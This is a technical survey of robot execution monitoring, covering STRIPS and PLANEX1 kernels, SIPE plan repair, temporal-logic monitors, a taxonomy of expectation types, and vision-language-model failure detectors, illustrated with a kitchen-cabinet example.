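# Detecting robot failures with vision-language models and with explicit models of action effects

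## What it takes to notice that a robot action has failed

Execution monitoring is the branch of robotics concerned with checking whether a robot's actions are going as intended, either while they run or just after they end. The component that does this is called an execution monitor. A robot that follows a plan needs one because some of the plan's assumptions about the world turn out to be false. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, presented PLANEX1, an early plan executor for a wheeled robot, and gave three reasons for monitoring: an operation may not achieve its purpose, sensor data may be inaccurate, and mechanical tolerances introduce errors. These problems still affect robot arms today.

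The older way to build a monitor is to write down what each action requires and what it changes, then check the world against that description. Since 2022, many systems have instead used a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The VLM receives pictures of the attempt and a question about how it went.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a closed kitchen cabinet. It plans to open the cabinet, then grasp the cup. The robot pulls the door, but the door stops halfway and the cup stays out of the camera's sight. Without a monitor, the robot would still reach for the cup it cannot see. *DKPROMPT* (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to introduce a system that turns written action descriptions into questions for a VLM.

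### The cabinet as an action model

An action model is a written description of what must be true before an action and what the action changes. It consists of predicates, which are named true-or-false properties or relations, such as "the cabinet is open" or "the cup is in the cabinet". A precondition is a statement that must be true for the action to be executable. An effect is a statement that the action should make true or false. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the usual notation for such models, the two steps could look like this:

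```
(:action open-cabinet
  :parameters   (?c - cabinet ?o - cup)
  :precondition (and (in-view ?c) (inside ?o ?c) (not (open ?c)))
  :effect       (and (open ?c) (in-view ?o)))

(:action grasp-cup
  :parameters   (?o - cup ?c - cabinet)
  :precondition (and (open ?c) (in-view ?o) (inside ?o ?c) (hand-empty))
  :effect       (and (in-hand ?o) (not (inside ?o ?c)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

A term that begins with a question mark is a slot that the planner fills with a particular object. These models are simpler than real ones. In them, opening the cabinet is enough to bring the cup into view, whereas the planning files behind DKPROMPT use a separate "find" action for that.

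The format goes back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a note on a planning program for the same Stanford Research Institute robot project. The note describes each action by its name, preconditions and effects, and splits the effects into an add list and a delete list. To predict the world after an action, the program removes the delete list D from its current set of statements S and inserts the add list A, which gives S′ = (S − D) ∪ A. It assumes that every statement on neither list stays as it was. Without that assumption, somebody would have to list everything each action leaves unchanged (opening a cabinet does not move the fridge), and the program would have to prove those things again after each step.

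The monitor gets its expectations from the prediction S′. An expectation is a statement that should be true at a given point if execution is going as planned. After the first step, the cabinet should be open, the cup should be visible and still inside, and the robot's hand should still be empty. A discrepancy is a mismatch between an expectation and what the robot observes, such as the missing cup in this example.

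A mismatch is not always a problem. Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of the older work, separates detecting a mismatch from judging whether it matters for the rest of the plan. The robot can ignore a plate that somebody has moved on the counter, and it can skip a step if somebody has already opened the cabinet. Fritz also explains why mismatches can't be eliminated. Some come from outside events, and others from what John McCarthy in 1977 named the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition under which an action has its intended effects. The model above has no precondition about child locks or swollen hinges, and adding both would still leave others out.

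All of this depends on grounding, which here means deciding from sensor data whether a predicate is true. (Planning papers also call a predicate "grounded" when its slots have been filled, which is a different meaning.) Grounding can be hard even for a predicate that looks simple. A door at 45 degrees is no longer closed, yet it may block the gripper. The DKPROMPT planning files have no predicate for "open", only one for "closed", which the opening action makes false. A check on a camera image of the half-open door could correctly confirm that effect, and the check on the cup would then expose the problem. The best evidence isn't always visual. Konečný, Stock and colleagues (2014) point out in *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics* that a robot may struggle to see whether it is holding a mug but can easily detect that its gripper won't close all the way.

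### Two ways to put the question

With a VLM in place of hand-built sensing, the monitor can check the first step in either of two ways.

| | Per-predicate check | Whole-action check |
|---|---|---|
| Question after the first step | "Is the cabinet open?" "Is the cup in view?" | "Did the robot successfully open the cabinet?" |
| Source of the wording | The effects of opening and the preconditions of grasping | The name of the step |
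| Plausible answers for the half-open door | "Yes" and "no" | "Yes" or "no", depending on how far counts as open |
| Information in a "no" | Which statement is false | That the step failed |

The wording on the right follows a template from *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023). A success detector is a model that takes an instruction and a recording of an attempt, and outputs whether the attempt succeeded.

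The half-open door is hard to judge with the whole-action question because the right answer depends on the robot's next step. Halfway would be enough to air the cabinet but not to reach the cup, and the question doesn't mention a cup. The per-predicate check includes the cup because the second step of the plan depends on it. A "no" about the cup also identifies which statement the system should correct before planning again.

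The whole-action question has the advantage of needing no action model. It can also cover side effects, which are changes during execution that are not among the action's intended effects. If the door knocks a glass off the shelf, for example, both per-predicate answers could still be "yes" with the glass in pieces on the floor. But even when asked the whole-action question, a VLM might not count the broken glass against a successful opening, since the question doesn't mention glasses.

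Asking more questions also gives the VLM more chances to be wrong. The grasping action above has four preconditions. If a VLM confirms a true statement 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it confirms all four in only about 81% of the cases where the robot could safely go ahead (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). The robot would stop unnecessarily in the other 19%. Real errors are probably not independent, because one badly lit image can cause several wrong answers at once, but adding checks still doesn't always make a monitor better.

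### Where the monitor sits, and where the written effects went

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the layout that had become standard for mobile robots by then. A planner, which Gat calls the deliberator, does the slow search for a course of action. A sequencer chooses the current skill and sets its parameters, and a controller at the bottom runs the fast feedback loops between sensors and motors. All three layers take part in monitoring. Gat wanted the bottom layer to "fail cognizantly", meaning that a skill should detect its own failure so that the layers above can recover. In the kitchen, the controller could detect that the door had stopped too early, the sequencer could pull again, and the planner could look for a different cup. A check on an action's effects fits most naturally in the sequencer, which keeps track of the current step. Gat notes that the position in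 the plan is already an implicit expectation, because a robot at step two acts as if step one had worked. If step one actually failed, the result can be what Gat calls "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

The STRIPS planner found plans by chaining actions together, so it needed a description of each action's effects to work out which actions became possible next. The monitor could reuse these descriptions with no extra work. Planners built on language models don't need written effects. In *Inner Monologue* (2022), a system by Huang, Xia and colleagues, a language model directs pretrained skills that take instructions in plain language, and receives text feedback from success detectors and scene descriptions. Such a planner can work from a skill's name, such as "open the cabinet", and whatever its training text contained about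 cabinets, so nobody has to write down that opening the cabinet makes the cup reachable.

The skills changed as well. Nilsson and Fikes already distinguished an action's description from the routine that moves the robot, but people wrote both by hand, so a programmer could build a test for success into the routine. Many newer skills are policies, learned controllers that turn observations into robot movements. A policy trained on demonstrations can open cabinets even though none of its code defines what counts as open.

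Researchers still study written models of action effects. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) compares VLMs that choose the actions themselves with VLMs that answer yes-or-no questions about preconditions and effects for a conventional planner. But a system no longer comes with a list of effects by default, so somebody has to decide whether one is worth writing. Without a list, people probably lose the ability to see in advance what the monitor will overlook, because they can't read a VLM's criteria for success the way they can read a list of effects. Omitting the list saves labour, since nobody has to write a new planning file each time the robot acquires a skill. The monitor can also at least attempt to judge tasks that no engineer had in mind.

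### Which failures, and which mistakes about them

Execution failures and planning failures require different evidence to detect. An execution failure is a suitable action that did not produce its intended result, like the half-open door. A planning failure is a plan that would miss the goal even if every action worked. For *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built examples of both to train a VLM. The execution failures include a gripper that never closes and a grasp that narrowly misses. The planning failures include missing steps and steps in the wrong order. In the kitchen, such a plan might never open the cabinet, or might have the robot reach for the cup before opening it.

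The final image alone may not show whether a failure came from the plan or its execution. Suppose the robot wrongly ends up holding a bowl. The mistake was in the plan if it included "grasp the bowl", but in the execution if the plan included "grasp the cup". Pacaud and colleagues therefore check the plan and each step separately. Their model judges a plan from the task, the proposed steps and an image of the starting scene. It judges a step from the task, a description of the step and images taken before and after it.

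An explicit action model rules out some planning failures. As Fikes describes it, STRIPS accepts a plan only after proving that each action's preconditions will hold in the predicted world, so it cannot leave out the opening step unless the action model is wrong. A language model that lists skill names offers no such proof, so its plans have more need of a separate check. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) complain that reported results usually pool planning and execution failures, even though one kind is much closer to solved than the other. Their *FailBench*, a collection of 2,197 recorded robot attempts, includes execution failures only.

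A monitor can miss a failure by accepting a half-open door as a success, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a door that is properly open. When a robot is at work, a false alarm may waste only a few seconds as the robot pulls at an open door, while a missed failure may send the arm into the door's edge. The consequences change when engineers use the monitor's verdicts to train a policy, because each missed failure rewards the policy for doing the job badly.

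Plain accuracy hides these differences when failures are rare. Imagine 100 attempts to open the cabinet, of which 20 fail, and a monitor with this record:

| | Monitor reports failure | Monitor reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Door not properly open (20) | 14 failures recognised | 6 missed failures |
| Door properly open (80) | 12 false alarms | 68 successes recognised |

The monitor is right 82 times out of 100. That sounds respectable until one compares it with a monitor that reports success every time without looking, which is right 80 times. Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It is the average of the share of failures recognised and the share of successes recognised:

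balanced accuracy = ½ × (14/20 + 68/80) = ½ × (0.70 + 0.85) = 0.775

A monitor that always gives the same answer scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.50 on average. Navasardyan and colleagues use the measure because these baselines stay at 0.50 even though the mix of failures and successes varies across their sources.

Balanced accuracy does not show whether a monitor is biased towards answering "success" or "failure". One that recognised 17 of the 20 failures and 56 of the 80 successes would also score 0.775, with half as many missed failures and twice as many false alarms. Both biases occur in practice. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of one of the strongest VLMs they tested and found that it tended to conclude "success" when the pictures were ambiguous. Two detectors trained specifically to find robot failures answered "failure" almost regardless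 of the recording. One scored perfectly on the only source that contained nothing but failures, and roughly 0.50 on the rest.

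## Checks derived from the plan itself

The case for explicit expectations rests on the fact that planning already produces most of what a monitor needs, so designers don't have to invent a separate test for every possible failure. The proofs behind a STRIPS plan, for each action's preconditions and for the goal, use particular statements about the world. As long as those statements stay true during execution, the proofs still apply and the robot can continue. If one becomes false, the proof that used it shows which later step may fail.

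### PLANEX1 and its kernels

PLANEX1 came out of the Stanford Research Institute's work on the robot Shakey, which lasted from 1966 to 1972, as Nilsson (1984) relates in *Shakey The Robot*. It receives three things from STRIPS: the sequence of actions, the statements that each action adds, and the statements that STRIPS used in its proofs. From these it computes kernels. A kernel is the set of statements that must hold at one point in the plan for the remaining steps to reach the goal. A plan of n steps has n + 1 kernels, and the computation runs backwards:

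- The last kernel, K(n+1), contains the statements that prove the goal.
- Each earlier kernel, K(i), contains the statements that prove the preconditions of action i, plus everything in K(i+1) that action i does not itself add.

The kitchen plan becomes a useful example with a third step, in which the robot puts the cup on a table that has to be clear:

| Step | Requires | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
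| 1. Open the cabinet | cabinet in view, cabinet closed, cup inside | cabinet open, cup in view | cabinet closed |
| 2. Grasp the cup | cabinet open, cup in view, cup inside, hand empty | cup in hand | cup inside, hand empty |
| 3. Put the cup on the table | cup in hand, table clear | cup on table, hand empty | cup in hand, table clear |

The goal is "cup on table", so that statement alone makes up K4. Step 3 adds it, so it drops out of K3, which contains only what step 3 requires. Working back to the start gives:

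```
K4 = {cup on table}
K3 = {cup in hand, table clear}
K2 = {cabinet open, cup in view, cup inside, hand empty, table clear}
K1 = {cabinet in view, cabinet closed, cup inside, hand empty, table clear}
```

No action adds "table clear", so it stays in every kernel back to K1. If somebody puts a vase on the table while the robot is opening the cabinet, K1, K2 and K3 all become false, and the robot detects the problem before it has taken the cup out. A plate on the counter appears in no kernel, so people can move it without making any kernel false.

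Before each step, PLANEX1 checks the kernels, starting with the last, until it finds a true one. If that is K4, the task is complete. Otherwise the kernel determines the next action, so K3 leads to step 3, K2 to step 2, and so on. This lets the robot skip or retry steps without separate instructions for either. Because the search starts from the end, the robot skips the first two steps if somebody hands it the cup, which makes K3 true. If the gripper closes on air, K2 is still true and the robot grasps again.

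When no kernel is true, PLANEX1 calls STRIPS again and gives it each kernel as a separate goal. The robot then only has to get back to some point on the old plan, which Fikes expected to take one or two extra steps in many cases. This could happen with the half-open cabinet door, where K1 is false because the door is no longer closed and K2 is false because the cup is not in view. If the robot has an action for closing cabinets, STRIPS can plan to shut the door, which would make K1 true again and let the robot retry opening it.

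Testing the kernels one at a time would be wasteful, because they share so many statements and each test requires a run of a theorem prover. Fikes therefore arranged the statements in a triangular table. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, developed this format further and called it a triangle table. Each row contains what one step needs, and each column shows where it comes from:

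| Needed by | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | cabinet in view, cabinet closed, cup inside | | | |
| Step 2 | cup inside, hand empty | cabinet open, cup in view | | |
| Step 3 | table clear | | cup in hand | |
| Goal | | | | cup on table |

K(i) is the rectangle from row i down to the bottom row, and from the first column of statements through the column for step i − 1. K2, for example, covers the lower three rows and the first two columns of statements. PLANEX1 scans the table roughly from left to right and from bottom to top, and one false entry rules out every kernel that contains it. With a vase on the table, the scan finds "cup on table" false, which rules out K4, and then "table clear" false, which rules out the other three, so two tests show that the robot needs a new plan. Fikes and colleagues conjectured that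 no other scan that always finds the highest true kernel needs fewer tests on average, but they had no proof.

### What the kernels guarantee

If the statements in K(i) are true in the robot's actual surroundings and every action has the effects in its description, the robot can execute the plan from step i onward and will complete the task. Fikes compares the kernels to the assertions in Robert Floyd's method of proving programs correct. K(i) is also minimal, since removing any statement would mean that some later precondition or the goal is no longer guaranteed. Proponents see this as the main attraction of the approach, because the monitor checks everything the rest of the plan depends on and nothing else.

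Both conditions matter. The condition on effects fails if, for example, the gripper is too weak to hold the cup. K2 then stays true after every failed grasp, and the robot tries again. The published algorithm doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the robot could keep grasping forever. Fikes and colleagues discuss actions that consistently fail to produce a listed effect and name three remedies, without giving an algorithm for any of them: remove the effect from the description, narrow the preconditions to cases where the effect does occur, or fix the routine that moves the robot.

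Fikes's example shows how much the other condition matters. Shakey has to push three boxes together. Its stored model of the world contains three mistakes: it misplaces box 1, which is already next to box 2, it omits box 5, and it shows a closed door as open. STRIPS produces a six-step plan in which Shakey goes to box 1, pushes it to box 2, goes to the next room, goes to box 3, pushes box 3 into the first room, and finally pushes it to box 2.

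| Search | First true kernel found | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K1 | Go to box 1 | The robot bumps into box 5. The movement routine backs up, takes a picture and adds the box to the model. |
| 2 | K1 | Go to box 1 again | The robot arrives but touches nothing. The routine takes a picture and corrects the position of box 1. |
| 3 | K3 | Go to the next room | The model now has box 1 next to box 2, so the robot skips the push. It finds the door closed, and the routine corrects the model. |
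| 4 | None | Plan again | STRIPS finds a five-step detour through two other doors, which brings box 3 into the first room. |
| 5 | K6 | Push box 3 to box 2 | The last kernel becomes true and PLANEX1 reports success. |

Fikes calls this an anticipated scenario, so it describes the behaviour he designed rather than a recorded run. In it, the same search through the kernels results in a skipped push, a repeated move and a new plan.

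It also shows that PLANEX1 detected none of the three mistakes. The routine moving the robot at the time made each correction, in response to a bump, a missing contact or a closed door. PLANEX1 tested its kernels against the stored model, so it could react only after a routine had changed that model. If a box had slipped away from the push bar unnoticed and the model had recorded the push as a success, the last kernel would have been true in the model, and PLANEX1 would have reported success with the boxes apart. The laboratory knew that the model could differ from the world. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (Munson, 1971) distinguishes the external world from the robot's model of it.

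There is some evidence from the physical robot, Shakey. By 1972 the system could replace the particular rooms, doors and boxes in a plan with slots, much as an action model does, and fill the slots differently during execution. Fikes and colleagues describe a filmed experiment in which Shakey was supposed to cross a second room into a third but found a box blocking the door. PLANEX filled the slots in the first kernel differently, and the robot went through a fourth room instead, without a call to STRIPS. This is one incident, with no count of how often such recoveries worked.

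### Planning when to look

A kernel specifies what must be true but not how the robot should check it. *Generating Perception Requests and Expectations to Verify the Execution of Plans* (Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi, 1986) describes a program that fills this gap, written for an experimental robot system. The program analyses a plan, inserts requests for perception where appropriate, and predicts the sensor values the robot should receive. If the readings match the predictions during execution, the system concludes that the plan has worked.

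In the kitchen, such a program might insert measurements of the door's angle after the first step and the gripper's width after the second. The predicted width would be that of the cup's handle, so a reading of zero would reveal a failed grasp regardless of what the stored model contained. The robot would no longer rely on the movement routine alone to detect the failure.

Deriving checks from a plan takes more knowledge than STRIPS had. The add list for grasping contains "cup in hand" but nothing about gripper widths, so someone has to specify which sensor readings correspond to each effect. Sensing also takes time, so Doyle and colleagues discuss heuristics for limiting how much a robot verifies. They also discuss ways of analysing a plan at several levels of abstraction so that the choice of check fits the context.

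### Finding what an unexpected event breaks

PLANEX1 can find a point at which to rejoin the plan, but it can't change the steps from there on. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a planner that can also repair the plan. SIPE (System for Interactive Planning and Execution Monitoring) links every goal to the later step that depends on it, so it can look up how long the goal has to stay true. A goal that is already true when the planner reaches it is called a "phantom". It needs no action, but SIPE keeps monitoring it because something may undo it. In the kitchen plan, "table clear" would be a phantom.

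When something unexpected happens, a user types in the new facts as ready-made predicates. SIPE inserts them into the plan as the effects of an imaginary action called "Mother Nature", which takes place right after the action that the robot has just carried out. This is a neat trick, since the planner already has the machinery for working out what an action's effects do to later steps. SIPE then deduces further changes. If block D is now on block R2, for instance, R2 is no longer clear. Because the plan contains its own reasons, Wilkins argues, only six kinds of problem can arise:

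| Problem | Default response |
|---|---|
| The last action missed its purpose | Add the purpose to the plan as a new goal |
| An earlier phantom that a later step still needs is false | Try a different object, and if none fits, make the phantom a goal |
| An action uses a value that is now unknown | Put a test before the action to see whether the value is known |
| A phantom further on in the plan will be false | Make the phantom a goal |
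| A precondition further on will be false | Try a different object, and if none fits, remove the part of the plan that relied on the precondition and plan it again |
| Parallel branches have finished without all their joint results | Add goals for the missing results |

Unusually, a precondition in SIPE tests whether a method suits the situation, and the planner never tries to make it true. If it becomes false, the method was the wrong choice, so SIPE goes back up to the goal the method was meant to achieve.

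In Wilkins's example with toy blocks, the task is to put block A on block C and, in parallel, any blue block on any red one. The plan uses the blue block B2 and the red block R2. While A is moving, the user reports that block D has landed on R2. SIPE finds that the phantom "R2 is clear" has become false, looks for another clear red block, and replaces R2 with R1, leaving the rest of the plan unchanged. In a second version, the task rules out R1, so no substitute exists. SIPE then turns "R2 is clear" into a goal, and the planner adds a step that first puts D back on the table.

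An earlier system by Hayes would have deleted everything that depended on any effect of the failed decision, including parts that were still sound. SIPE removes only the parts that have a problem, and it can shorten the plan when an event has already done a later action's job. But it assumes that no more has gone wrong than the new facts imply. After a report that A is no longer on B, it deduces that B is clear (unless it knows of another block there) without checking whether B is still in place. It also has no check for the same error recurring after the same repair, much like PLANEX1 with the weak gripper. Wilkins presents this work as one part of a solution for mobile robots, and his examples illustrate the program's reasoning without measuring how often a robot recovers.

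### Conditions that must hold over time

PLANEX1 and SIPE test statements at single points in the plan. A drone that carries a box across a disaster area can drop it halfway, and a monitor that checks the world only between actions won't find out until the drone arrives. Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008), in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, built a system for unmanned helicopters that checks conditions continuously. The conditions are formulas in a temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. The helicopters pick up boxes with an electromagnet, and one formula for that action is:

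◇[0,5000] □[0,1000] attached(uav, box)

Times are in milliseconds. The box must stay attached for a full second, starting at some moment within the first five seconds. This duration rules out cases where the magnet catches the box only briefly, which could pass a check at a single moment.

The system tests formulas by a method called progression. Each time a new reading of the world arrives, the program works out which part of the formula it settles and keeps the rest for the next reading. For example, the simpler formula "attached within 5,000 milliseconds" might be checked every 100 milliseconds. If the box isn't attached at the first reading, the remaining formula is "attached within 4,900 milliseconds". If it is attached, the formula becomes true and the program can drop it. If the time runs out before the box is attached, the formula becomes false and the system starts a recovery procedure.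 The program doesn't have to store the history of the flight, because the remaining formula contains everything relevant.

Many of these monitors come straight from the plan. The program can turn a precondition into a check at the start of an action, an effect into a check during the action or at its end, and a maximum duration into a deadline. The most useful ones for the dropped box come from what planning researchers call causal links. The action "attach box" makes "attached" true, the later action "detach box" requires it, and no action in between changes it. The planner can find this out by analysing the plan, and it then generates a monitor for the whole flight:

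executing-attach-box U (attached U executing-detach-box)

The temporal formula requires the attaching action to continue until the box is attached, and the box must then stay attached until the helicopter starts to detach it. A kernel for any point between the two actions would also contain "attached", but the program tests the formula with every reading, not just between actions.

Kvarnström and colleagues criticize monitors that predict the complete state of the world and compare it with the sensor readings, because a mismatch need not harm the plan and so much sensing may take many resources or even interfere with the mission. In their system, the designer marks which preconditions and effects need a monitor. The monitor formulas can also allow for noise. A rule that the speed must never exceed a limit would raise an alarm after one bad reading, so the designer can instead require the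 speed to drop back below the limit within a certain time and stay there for a while, although this slows detection.

Checking the rules takes very little computation. With readings ten times a second, 5% of the helicopter's 1.4 GHz processor could handle 125 copies of the rule "this condition must never stay false for more than a second", even with the worst-case sequence of readings. Getting and processing the sensor data was more likely to be the bottleneck. The evidence that the monitors catch real failures is weaker. The team combined flight tests with simulations that used the real flight control software, and reported that the system had detected a variety of failures, but gave no detection rate. It tested the box deliveries only in simulation, because the winch and magnet were still under development.

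### Five kinds of expectation

By the 2010s there were many systems of this kind, and they disagreed about what a robot should expect. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, sorted the answers into a taxonomy. Five of its categories concern the outside world. (A sixth concerns the system's own reasoning, such as whether it has produced an explanation after a discrepancy.)

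- **Immediate expectations** are the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next one.
- **State expectations** are the complete state that the add and delete lists predict from the initial state.
- **Informed expectations** come from the same calculation, but it starts from an empty set. They contain only what the robot's actions have made true so far and not undone.
- **Regression expectations** start from the goal and work backwards: R(i−1) = (R(i) − A(i)) ∪ P(i), where A(i) is what action i adds and P(i) is what it requires.
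- **Goldilocks expectations** use the same backward calculation but start from the informed expectations for the end of the plan, not from the goal.

The formula for regression expectations is the kernel rule from 1971. R(i−1) is the set of conditions that must hold after action i − 1, and therefore before action i, so it equals K(i). Muñoz-Avila and colleagues credit the idea to planning work from 1993 and 2007, but PLANEX1 had already used it.

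In the kitchen plan, three events are enough to tell all five kinds apart. Somebody moves the plate on the counter, somebody puts a vase on the table during step 1, or the cabinet door swings shut during step 2 just after the cup has come out. The second column lists the positive statements that each kind contains after step 2, and the other columns show whether the event causes a discrepancy at the next check:

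| Kind | Expected after step 2 | Plate moves | Vase on the table | Door swings shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | cup in hand, table clear | No | Not until after step 2 | No |
| State | cabinet in view, cabinet open, cup in view, cup in hand, table clear, plate on counter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informed | cabinet open, cup in view, cup in hand | No | No | Yes |
| Regression | cup in hand, table clear | No | Yes | No |
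| Goldilocks | cabinet open, cup in view, cup in hand, table clear | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the vase could make the plan fail, and regression expectations are the only kind that flags the vase and nothing else. After step 2, the immediate expectations contain the same two statements as the regression expectations because only one step is left. After step 1, however, they lack "table clear", so a robot using them takes the cup out of the cabinet before it detects the vase.

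Immediate expectations have a more serious weakness, which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate with a robot that has to switch on several beacons. If an opponent switches one off after the robot has moved on, the robot never finds out, because the beacon's state is neither an effect of the last action nor a precondition of the next. The robot then finishes the plan with the goal unmet. The other four kinds all rule this out, except for informed expectations when the goal was already true at the start. However, they may not detect the failure until the end of the plan. With informed expectations, the robot would still carry the cup all the way to the occupied table, but it wouldn't then count the task as complete.

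State expectations, by contrast, check too much. A vehicle that uses them may replan because of mud that isn't on its route. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, experiments have consistently shown that agents reach their goals more often with state expectations than with immediate ones, and that informed expectations need less sensing than state expectations while still achieving all the goals. They also rank regression as needing the least sensing of the four kinds that guarantee the goal. That ranking can't hold at every step, because after step 1 of the kitchen plan, the informed set has two statements and the regression set has five.

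Other kinds of expectations are still used because regression expectations need an explicit goal to start from. Many planners instead take a task, such as "serve the coffee", and use written recipes to break it down into executable actions. This is called hierarchical task network planning, and such a planner may never have a statement of what should be true at the end. Goldilocks expectations get round this by treating everything the plan has achieved as if it were the goal. The last column of the table shows the drawback of this approach. The monitor reacts when the cabinet door swings shut, because nobody specified whether the cabinet needed to stay open.

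For quantities such as fuel, some systems predict a range, lower both ends by the expected consumption, and treat only a value outside the range as a discrepancy. This works for state expectations, but in 2019 Muñoz-Avila and colleagues knew of no regression or informed version for numbers. For actions with several possible outcomes, one version of regression assumes that the outcomes are equally likely and treats a missing statement as a discrepancy only if there is at least a 50% chance that the rest of the plan needs it.

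Immediate expectations, the simplest kind, are still in use. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) check them in a system for simulated rescue boats and survey aircraft, although one of the three helped to write the taxonomy. They use this kind because the designer can write the expected values into each action's definition without modifying the planner, and can choose which effects are worth checking.

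The rescue boat loses time because it detects failures late. It collects survivors of a tsunami from the coasts of several islands and takes them to a base, and waves can wash people overboard on the way. The boat detects the loss only after the delivery action, when fewer people get off than it had recorded. It then has to go back and search the last area it surveyed. With unlimited time and waves on at least 10% of the map, boats that went back saved many more people than boats that didn't, but most of that advantage disappeared with a limit of 1,000 time steps. Rizzo had already compared boats with and without accumulated expectations in 2025. With such expectations, the boat would check at every move between the rescue and the base that the survivors were still aboard. It could then turn round as soon as somebody fell in, provided it could count its passengers at sea.

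## Where hand-written action models fell short

The people who built the classical monitors knew most of their weaknesses. Wilkins listed three problems that SIPE avoided by assuming correct information about every unexpected event: turning sensor data into predicates, deciding how much effort to spend on checking suspect facts, and modelling unreliable sensors. He considered all three crucial for a mobile robot. Later researchers worked on these problems, mostly one at a time, and encountered two more: some effects cannot be sensed directly, and some action descriptions are wrong or incomplete.

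### From pixels to predicates

Wilkins called the first problem "pixels to predicates". SIPE could work out what follows if block D is on block R2, but a person had to type that fact in. Wilkins did let users mark a predicate as unknown, and the planner could then insert an action to find its value, followed by a separate branch of the plan for each answer. SIPE could therefore plan to look at a table, but it had no program that could carry out that action.

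By 2017, neural networks recognised objects well enough for a laboratory in Rome to try closing the gap. Puja, Grazioso and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-based deep execution monitoring*, built a monitor for a wheeled robot with one arm that fetches tools and puts them away. An ordinary PDDL planner supplies the actions. Before and after each action, the monitor takes the relations in its preconditions and effects, such as "the screwdriver is on the table", and tests only those:

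1. Two networks find the objects in the camera image and draw a box around each. The researchers trained one of them specifically on objects in a hand, because fingers hide part of what they hold.
2. A statistical model separates the object's pixels from the background inside the box, so that the program can read off the object's distance from a depth camera.
3. The program compares the two objects' positions and distances, then weights the result by how often those objects stand in that relation. Geometry alone isn't enough, since "inside" and "on" can look the same in a picture.

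The weighting in the third step could work against a monitor, because a failed action often leaves things in unusual places.

In the team's example, the robot reaches for a spray bottle and misses. The check on "holding" fails, while the check on "hand free" succeeds. The robot then looks around, using a search strategy it learned by trial and error, and finds the bottle on the floor. It changes "on the table" to "on the floor" in its plan and grasps again. Shakey's monitor could react only after a movement routine had corrected the stored model, whereas here the correction comes from the camera.

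The checks themselves were often wrong. Mauro, Alati and colleagues (2019), in *Deep execution monitor for robot assistive tasks*, from the same laboratory, reported better figures for the same 13 relations on a humanoid robot:

| Relation | Puja and colleagues | Mauro and colleagues | The 2019 system without depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand free | 62% | 91% | 68% |
| Holding | 79% | 88% | 56% |
| Inside | 75% | 87% | 57% |
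| On | 83% | 96% | 65% |
| Behind | 89% | 81% | 61% |
| Average of all 13 | 73.6% | 89% | 62% |

The robots and images differed, so the rise from 73.6% to 89% can't be attributed to any one improvement. The last column shows how much the later system depended on its depth camera. Even at 89%, four independent checks would all be correct only about 63% of the time.

Mauro and colleagues also tried their monitor in a warehouse, where the robot helped a technician with tasks such as removing a panel. They ran each task 50 times with each version of the system. On the four tasks every version could attempt, a planner with no visual monitoring but a complete description of the scene in advance succeeded in 23% to 52% of runs. The version with visual monitoring succeeded in 68% to 78%, and the version that also had a network to propose the next goal succeeded in 79% to 86%.

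Those are large gains, but the team left out failures of the robot's control system, including failed grasps and driving errors, which are largely what a monitor is meant to catch. The results therefore show that looking helped the robot keep track of the scene, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would have noticed a panel slipping from its hand. In the 2017 trials, failed grasps were the hardest failures to recover from, even though the experimenters had helped with some grasps by hand.

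Adding a predicate still required specialists. For the warehouse system, someone had defined each spatial relation in a look-up table and collected training images of objects missing from public image collections. The system's vocabulary had 42 terms, including terms for objects, and its vision became a limitation beyond about 2.5 metres. VLMs later made it possible to ask about a new predicate without training a new detector.

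### Effects that no sensor can confirm directly

Even a good object detector couldn't check every effect of an action. After "go to the kitchen", the robot should be in the kitchen, but no sensor detects this directly. The obvious check is the robot's estimate of its own position. If its wheels have slipped and it has ended up in the office next door, that estimate may still place it in the kitchen.

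Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2007), in *Semantic Knowledge-Based Execution Monitoring for Mobile Robots*, proposed using general knowledge about the world as a second source of evidence. From this knowledge, the monitor derives implicit expectations, which appear in no effect list but follow from one. For the kitchen, the derivation could go like this:

- The action's effect puts the robot in room 3.
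- The map classifies room 3 as a kitchen.
- Every kitchen has an oven and a sink.
- The robot should therefore be able to find an oven and a sink.

If it looks around and finds a desk and a printer instead, it has reason to doubt that it went through the right door.

Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2008) describe two versions of the method. The simpler one uses LOOM, a standard program for storing and reasoning with such knowledge, and assumes that actions always have the same effects and that sensing is reliable. Under these assumptions, a thorough search that finds no oven would be conclusive. The other uses probabilities to account for uncertainty in the action's effects, the sensing and the state of the world.

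A small calculation with made-up numbers shows why the second version is useful. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it has reached the kitchen, and the only alternative is the office. Its detector finds an oven in 80% of kitchens and wrongly reports one in 5% of offices. If it reports no oven, Bayes' rule gives

P(kitchen | no oven) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.65

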